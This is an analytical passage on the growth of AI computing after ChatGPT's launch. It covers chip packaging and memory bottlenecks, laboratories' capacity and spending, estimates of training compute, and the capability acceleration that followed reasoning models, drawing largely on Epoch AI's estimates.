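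The shortages began further up the supply chain. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculations, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data, and advanced packaging to join them. Most leading chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI, CoWoS places the logic die and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, with far denser connections than ordinary packaging can provide. A manufacturer with plenty of logic dies still can't finish chips without enough memory and packaging capacity.

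Logic dies, CoWoS packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but AI companies could obtain more logic dies much more easily than more of the other two. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could have doubled their use of advanced logic by outbidding makers of phones and laptops for another 12% of the total. Taking all the remaining packaging capacity would have raised their output by at most a ninth, and any further growth depended on suppliers adding capacity.

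Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, although memory was the larger expense throughout. Memory rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips carry more memory, with 141 gigabytes in an H200 compared with 80 in an H100. The quarterly component data start in 2024, so they can't show which part was scarcest when the first orders after ChatGPT's launch arrived.

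### From sale to use

Nvidia and other chip designers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a server builder rather than the company that will run the chips. The chips must then be built into servers, shipped to a data center and installed. Epoch AI assumes this takes between half a quarter and two quarters, with a central estimate of one quarter, but acknowledges that there is little detailed evidence.

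The best-documented case is CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. In May 2025 it reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. CoreWeave specializes in putting hardware into service quickly, and its figures leave out the time chips spend with a server builder, so they are probably near the low end.

When sales grow this fast, even a short delay between selling a chip and running it affects a large share of all chips, because many were sold recently. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them would have been running by then if the delay were one quarter, and about 12 million if it were two. A half-year delay would therefore leave 40% of the total not yet running. If the number of chips were growing 10% a year, the same delay would affect less than 5%.

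The assumed delay also changes the leading laboratories' estimated share of the world's running capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) together had about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 22% of the total if the delay is one quarter and 30% if it is two.

Using one delay for every chip introduces a further error. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which a third of chips go into service at once and the rest sit in storage for a year. If the total number of chips sold triples every year, 56% of them are running at any time. Assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give 33%, and using the true average delay of eight months would give 48%. Both estimates are too low because most chips in a fast-growing total are recent, and a single delay leaves out the recent chips that went straight into service.

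A constant delay shifts the curve of installed capacity without changing its growth rate, but a changing delay can look like a change in growth. If the whole industry had cut its delay from one quarter to nothing at the end of 2025, running capacity would have risen 25%, from 16 million to 20 million H100e, without any extra sales. The delay had lengthened earlier that year, when overheating server racks held up many Blackwell systems for months after cloud companies had received them, so sales in early 2025 overstate how much new capacity laboratories could use.

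### OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has published its total capacity over several years. The power capacity of its data centers rose from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Capacity roughly tripled each year, but the early figures are heavily rounded. The 0.2 GW could be between 0.15 and 0.25, and the 0.6 GW between 0.55 and 0.65, so capacity grew between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024 and between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold in 2025. These ranges are too wide to show whether growth sped up or slowed down between the two years.

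Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and uses that mix to convert power into computing capacity. A Blackwell chip does about 1.8 times as much computing per watt as an H100, so computing capacity rose faster than power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase.

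OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a second estimate of its computing capacity. This estimate is 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, almost the same as the power method gives, but 506,000 for the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 by the power method. OpenAI's computing therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 by the spending method, rather than 4.5-fold. A disagreement this large between two reasonable methods would hide a fairly large race effect.

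The documentation's central estimates for the five largest laboratories are:

| Laboratory | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1-fold |

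The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are partly guesses, because neither parent company reports how it divides its chips between frontier AI and businesses such as advertising. Meta's laboratory could have had between 124,000 and 480,000 H100e at the end of 2024. The five laboratories' combined computing grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's total stock of AI computing tripled, so their share of the total rose.

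Much of this capacity never goes into a frontier training run. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Its largest run could therefore have grown much faster or more slowly than its total capacity.

Anthropic's spending is better documented for 2026, because the company filed to go public. It reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

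Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing commitments alone in the third quarter. The company said this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The expense was a main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

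Anthropic's deal to rent the Colossus data centers weakens one part of Edelman and Ho's table, which lists renting as a quick option only below about $30 million of computing. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth over $5 billion. The deal also covers part of Colossus 2, and Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for both.

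From October 2026, Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is roughly $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, about three times the $1.30 to $1.60 charged in three-year contracts signed in August 2025. Prices rose in between, and the contracts may include different services, but the size of the gap suggests that Google will pay a lot to get chips immediately instead of waiting for a new data center. Rentals like these move chips between companies without adding to the world's total, so they can bring forward one laboratory's training run while delaying another's.

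### Whether growth has slowed

By December 2026, the slowdown that Edelman and Ho forecast in September 2025 had not appeared in laboratory spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Its spending had grown 2.4-fold the year before. Epoch AI reports that outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2026, which would nearly triple OpenAI's capacity again.

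When prices are rising, growth in spending somewhat overstates growth in computing power. If OpenAI paid 30% more for each hour on a chip, tripling its budget would buy only 2.3 times as many hours. Its computing power would probably grow by more than that, because long-term contracts protect it from part of the price increase and newer chips do more work for the money.

Growth in chip sales did slow, from sixfold to 2.5-fold, but at the start of 2024, well before the forecast. There are hints of a further slowdown since then, but Epoch AI found that they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations, because by July 2026 Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million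 H100e.

Anthropic has not waited for each step to earn money before paying for the next, though the forecast assumed that investors would. By the beginning of November 2026, it had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Some contracts run for up to 20 years, and some of the capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031. At the end of June, $321 billion of its signed leases had yet to begin, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

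Even so, the investors had seen a return before committing this much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in the year to September 2026. Edelman and Ho had allowed that better information might let investors judge an investment sooner, and a twelvefold rise in revenue is such information. The commitments are evidence against a long wait between steps, but they don't show whether a company is afraid of falling behind or struggling to serve its customers.

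It is too early to call the forecast wrong, because the laboratories have been growing partly by taking chips from other users. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing, and their share grows by a third each year. It would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from what Epoch AI estimates would be around $1 trillion. A slowdown caused by lead times would therefore be much easier to see in 2028 or 2029 than in 2026.

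### Chip factories

New factories are the slowest way to increase the supply of chips, and none of those opened so far was a response to ChatGPT. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later, which is consistent with Edelman and Ho's estimate of four to five years. TSMC announced a second Arizona factory on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, but a project of that size takes much longer than six days to plan.

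Government support for chipmaking also began too early to be a reaction. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes factories in the United States, in August 2022. Its supporters were mostly concerned with pandemic-era shortages and dependence on Asian suppliers. Any AI chips made in factories it helped pay for are therefore part of the old trend, even if they all go to OpenAI's competitors.

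The slow pace of factory construction has mattered less than one might infer from Edelman and Ho's table. AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic in 2025, so their designers could grow for years by taking a larger share of existing factories' output, which is faster than building new factories. The shortages that held back AI chips were in packaging and memory.

That room is limited too. If AI chips' use of advanced logic doubled every year while total output stayed the same, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. The first factories planned in response to ChatGPT could open from the end of 2026, shortly before AI companies would need them at that growth rate.

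## Estimates of the compute used in training runs

Estimates of training compute show no obvious surge to match the 2023 surge in chip sales. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold), and it reported no break in the trend after ChatGPT's launch.

### Tests for a change in growth

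A single growth rate for the whole period can hide a change partway through. Suppose compute grew fourfold a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2022, then 6.25-fold a year until the end of 2025. Total growth over the six years would be the same as with steady fivefold annual growth (4³ × 6.25³ = 5⁶). At the end of 2022, compute would be about half of what steady growth gives, and estimates for closed models can easily be wrong by that much.

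In May 2024, Epoch AI tested whether training compute had departed from steady exponential growth, using its data on notable models, which are those that are heavily cited, set a record or are widely used. It compared steady growth with a growth rate that changes on one date, a sudden jump, and growth that keeps speeding up. None of the alternatives fit clearly better, but Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration. For models released since February 2022, it found that compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

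When Epoch AI fitted a jump to notable language models alone, the best-fitting date was November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched, but this is probably a coincidence. The estimated growth after that date was 71-fold a year, with a plausible range from 3.9-fold to almost 10,000-fold. Steady growth was the better description in about two-thirds of the samples that Epoch AI redrew from its data.

The clearer changes were slowdowns that came before ChatGPT. Growth in training compute among the ten largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Among the largest models of all kinds, growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the available hardware, whereas runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

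GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fit the older trend of fourfold to fivefold growth a year. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth at that rate from GPT-3 would give 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ by Gemini Ultra's announcement. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵.

These tests came too early to detect most of any race effect. The first models trained on chips ordered in response to ChatGPT would have come out between about April and June 2024, just as Epoch AI's data ended. Its method also excluded any break that left fewer than ten models on one side, which made a very recent change in the largest models almost impossible to detect.

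### How good the estimates are

In *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method (both shown earlier for Llama 2 70B) because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization, the share of its chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%. Developers of closed models rarely publish the information either method needs, so for GPT-4 Epoch AI used secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

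As a fallback, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate a closed model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which had used 1.0 × 10²⁴.

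Comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of older models overstates its training compute, because developers learn to get better scores from the same compute. An analyst who relied on this method could mistake better algorithms for faster growth in training compute. Epoch AI therefore did not use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, or for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering.

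The database labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning a 90% interval within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively. If compute grows fivefold a year, errors that large equal about 8, 17 and 26 months of growth. Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate, but puts the same figure in a higher-confidence category in its list of the largest models.

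In mid-2025 that list had 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight had no numerical compute estimate, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had a high-precision estimate, while most of the Meta and xAI models did. The most precise estimates are therefore for runs by developers that publish their methods or talk about their clusters, which are not always the developers with the best models.

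Estimates of training compute can vary widely by method. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, benchmark scores imply 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to nine times the benchmark figure. The hardware estimate is probably more accurate because it relies on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona rather than the model's test results.

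Public estimates are sparsest for the most recent models. Epoch AI's overview of its findings, parts of which are out of date, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is only slightly more than the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. If compute grew fivefold a year from that point, the largest run would use about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Either growth has slowed sharply or the largest recent runs are missing from the public estimates, and the estimates alone are not enough to tell which.

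### Training dates instead of release dates

For a few large models, enough is known to replace the release date with the approximate end of pretraining.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Pretraining ended | Public release | Chips ordered after November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | August 2022 | March 2023 | None |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Probably between May and December 2023 | February 2024 | Few, if any |
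| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Between April and July 2024 | July 2024 | Possible, but Meta probably ordered earlier |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.6 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | About September 2024 | Early 2025 | Probably most |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Early January 2025 | February 2025 | All |

Google was already training Gemini in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's launch, so chips ordered after the launch could hardly have arrived before training began. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, according to Robi Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. At 40% utilization, the run would have taken about 67 days. Meta was still training the model in mid-April 2024, so the run probably began no earlier than February, which left plenty of time for chips ordered after ChatGPT's launch to arrive.

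OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 in May 2024. Nvidia sold only about 32,000 H100s to all its customers in the last quarter of 2022, so most of the chips in a cluster of 40,000 or more must have arrived later. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are therefore the first very large runs in the table that probably depended on chips bought after the race began.

The estimated growth rate of training compute also depends on whether models are dated by their release or by the end of training. Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. Their releases were 23 months apart, which implies growth of 4.9-fold a year and matches Epoch AI's trend. But their training runs ended about 29 months apart, which implies only 3.6-fold a year. The intervals differ because OpenAI waited six to seven months after training to release GPT-4, while xAI released Grok 3 after six weeks.

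Growth may even have slowed after GPT-4. By release dates, compute grew 4.6-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If OpenAI held GPT-3 for less time before release than GPT-4, growth between the two training runs was faster still. But the comparison depends heavily on Epoch AI's uncertain estimate of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 used half as much, growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3 rises to 4.9-fold a year by training dates, and growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 falls to 3.6-fold a year by release dates, so growth could have sped up after GPT-4 instead.

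### Longer runs, experiments and several sites

Training compute can also grow at a different rate from the number of chips. The simplest reason is that developers train for longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 frontier language models that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5).

Training time can't grow this way indefinitely. A developer that waits can start with better chips and better algorithms, so a very long run produces a weaker model than a shorter one that began later. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, fivefold growth in training compute would then fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips for each run.

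Longer training runs lengthen the lag between an investment decision and the resulting model. Extrapolating back from nine months in 2027 gives a typical frontier run of about three months in mid-2024 and about six in mid-2026. The lead-time model's allowance of three months for pretraining is therefore about right for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, but about three months too short for models trained in 2026.

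The measured components of the growth don't fully account for it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power used for frontier runs grew about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Multiplied by 1.4 for longer runs, this gives 3.4-fold, well short of fivefold. Better utilization might add another factor of 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI estimated this from only 22 models. The remaining gap may arise because hardware and training times are known for only some models, which may not be typical.

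Laboratories also choose how much of their computing to devote to final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

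A training run that accounts for a small share of a laboratory's annual spending can still use a large share of its chips for a few months. OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and just under 400,000 a year later, so perhaps 200,000 in the middle of 2024. GPT-4.5's cluster would have been a fifth to a half of that. A laboratory that already uses this much of its capacity for one run can't increase the share many times over, so it needs new chips for its next large increase in training compute.

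Paying customers have used much of the new capacity. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on serving its users, according to investor documents that include forecasts for the last quarter. Its 2025 spending was split about evenly between the two. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving users, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. If a laboratory triples its chips but the share used for research falls from three-quarters to half, its research computing only doubles.

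A developer that needs more chips than one site holds can spread a training run over several sites. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute needed for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI had to change its training software to use more than one cluster. The capacity of the largest data center is therefore not a firm limit on the largest run, and a company may be able to train a larger model before its new campus opens.

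### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had several times as many chips in 2025 as in 2024, yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to reasoning methods. Before September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods improved post-training enough that a developer could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance of a $200 million pretraining run. The tenfold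 reduction is a rough estimate based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could manage with less compute, but it could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks competition left OpenAI too little time for the additional experiments and training data this would have required. Anthropic's models had been better at coding, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Many people had also expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

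If Epoch AI is right, the race made OpenAI's main model of 2025 smaller. Racing can therefore reduce the compute used in a single run while increasing total spending. This is an outside interpretation, since OpenAI has not published the compute used for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. It also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5.

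Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. The fivefold trend describes the largest runs, and for much of this period the largest models were not clearly the best.

Epoch AI expected the largest runs to start growing again, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months. Any further increase would add substantially to the total, so developers could not keep up this pace for much more than a year.

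### Nesov's two-year steps

Growth in training compute may also be less smooth than a trend line implies. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a series of large steps, in which a company builds a training system, uses it for about two years and then moves to one roughly 12 times as fast.

| Year | Training system | Peak 16-bit operations per second | Possible training run (FLOP) |
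|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells at Abilene | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ |

Raw computing speed rises about 160-fold over the four years, or 3.55-fold a year. This is slower than Epoch AI's trend, which includes growth in training time, whereas Nesov assumes that each of the newer runs lasts about three and a half months. Multiplying 3.55 by Epoch AI's 1.4-fold annual growth in training time gives almost exactly fivefold growth a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend. Both numbers are rough, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows that the two accounts can be consistent.

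The steps make a race effect harder to find. Data ending just before the 2024 systems came into use would show little growth since GPT-4, while data ending a few months later would show a sudden jump. Neither would reveal much about the long-term rate. The steps show no acceleration, since the 2024 system was about 14 times as fast as its predecessor and the 2026 system about 11 times. But the series starts in 2022, so it can't show whether steps were smaller before ChatGPT.

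Nesov estimates that a 100,000-H100 system costs $4 billion to $5 billion and that Abilene costs $22 billion to $28 billion. Continuing at the same pace would require a $140 billion system in 2028 and a $770 billion one in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 system barely plausible and the 2030 one very unlikely without a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute growth would fall to about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves.

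A reply to the post instead uses chip supply to estimate growth, with a similar result of about 3.4-fold a year. It assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year, production of AI chips grows 1.65-fold and the share of the world's AI chips used in a single run grows 1.5-fold. The growth in share is a form of reallocation on a world scale, and it has to stop eventually even if chip factories keep expanding.

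### Three readings of steady growth

If the fivefold trend continued after ChatGPT, the race may have had no effect on the largest runs, it may have prevented a slowdown, or its effect may not have appeared yet.

The argument that the race had no effect on training compute is that the growth rate predates it. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and extrapolating from GPT-3 gives roughly the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. OpenAI and its rivals might have kept scaling at this rate without a race because larger models kept getting better. If so, plans and hardware contracts from before November 2022 should already include clusters about as large as those of 2024. Meta's budget is one such document, but it was mostly meant to improve recommendations. Nobody has published a comparable plan from OpenAI and Microsoft for the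 model after GPT-4.

The trend depends on developers spending more each year, however. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year. A budget of $1 million was much easier to multiply than one of several hundred million dollars. Growth had already slowed around 2018, when developers began to need dedicated clusters, and it might have slowed again in 2023 if the release of ChatGPT had not led investors to fund larger runs.

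If companies had kept spending the same amount on each new training cluster after GPT-4, better chips and longer runs would still have raised training compute about twofold a year. By a rough calculation, the largest run would have reached about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP by January 2025, a quarter of what Grok 3 used. In that case, the race would have raised the compute of the largest run by a factor of four, even though the trend line shows no bend. This is close to an upper limit, because spending is very unlikely to have stopped rising altogether without a race. Budgets or investor documents from 2022 that planned for slower growth would be evidence of a smaller effect.

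The remaining possibility is that the effect will come through new campuses. The first models trained in fully operating buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle were not due until 2026, a year with few public estimates of training compute. Spending has risen. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A delayed effect would appear as runs above the old trend in 2026 and 2027, and would take time to distinguish from errors in the estimates.

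The size of the new campuses is some reason to doubt a large delayed effect. If OpenAI started a three-and-a-half-month run when all of Abilene was operating in November 2026, the run would finish around the beginning of March 2027. Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 3 implies about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, almost four times Nesov's estimate for the site. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double that estimate, and a longer run or a second site could raise it further, but OpenAI would need several of these changes to stay on the trend.

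Computing capacity at the industry's largest data center has grown about 3.3-fold a year. With runs lengthening 1.4-fold a year, training compute could grow about 4.6-fold a year. That is about the rate needed to continue the trend, provided a company uses nearly all of the largest site for one run. Competition may instead lead companies to carry out more large runs. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory with a million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. A trend based on the largest models would leave out most of these runs.

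Reliable compute figures for models trained in 2026 and 2027 would show whether a delayed acceleration has occurred. But determining whether the race prevented a slowdown or had no effect requires evidence about what companies would have spent without it, because compute would follow the same fivefold growth trend in either case.

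## Capability scores and the acceleration since 2024

Training compute has grown at a steady rate since before ChatGPT's launch, but scores on capability tests began to rise faster in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward.

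METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch AI, growth in this horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024. A speedup of that size would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

These dates are 16 to 23 months after ChatGPT's launch. The first models trained on chips ordered in response to the launch were due around spring 2024, so the timing fits a delayed race effect. It also fits the arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024.

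### Dating the change

To date the break in the ECI, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score when they came out. It fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet, and got the smallest errors with 8 April 2024. The two lines scored better than a single line on two standard criteria that penalize extra complexity. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines scored better in 90% of the samples by one criterion and in about 80% by the other.

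The acceleration is much more certain than its date. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which covers the predicted first releases of models trained on reallocated chips and of models trained on newly bought ones. Early scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-3.5 a score of 119, with an interval from 104 to 122.

Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration even though the interval ends before OpenAI released its first ones, because the method required the two lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden jump. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and to the other record-setting models, which gained 6. When the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, their line was already almost 5 points above the other. Extended backward, it crosses the lower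 line in early February 2024, seven months before that release. A jump in September can therefore look like a gradual change that began earlier in the year.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight candidate curves for four measures of AI capability. The measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The candidates are a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curves that keep getting steeper.

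Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. This is a harder test than fitting the whole record at once, because a curve that follows past scores closely may still predict badly. Epoch AI also ran the comparison on daily values interpolated between releases, so that more frequent releases could not be mistaken for faster progress.

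Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. These lines captured both a one-time jump in reasoning models' scores and their faster improvement, at two to three times the rate of other models. Some curves that steepen over time predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Its September update gives some support to a straight line, since the best score among reasoning models had risen at a roughly constant rate for 21 months.

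A single straight line fitted the WeirdML scores best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change in slope.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming. Laboratories have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may have sped up less. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with data from inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

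Another problem is that Epoch AI's September update counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so for most of the record the label only separates earlier models from later ones. The steeper slope therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed around that time, such as better hardware.

### A new method or new chips

The best evidence for the new method comes from the months when laboratories were releasing both reasoning and non-reasoning models, because the hardware was much the same. The table compares each developer's first reasoning model in Epoch AI's data with the developer's best earlier model.

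| Developer | Best previous model (ECI) | Reasoning model (ECI) | Release of reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 version (129) | o1-mini (137) | 12 September 2024 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | DeepSeek-R1 (140) | 20 January 2025 | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (135) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (136) | 21 January 2025 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (134) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) | 24 February 2025 | 8 |

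Every developer except Google gained more points than the record for non-reasoning models typically rose in a year. DeepSeek's R1 started from the same pretrained model as V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴, so DeepSeek got a year's worth of progress from about 18% more training compute. GPT-5 later scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although it probably took less training compute.

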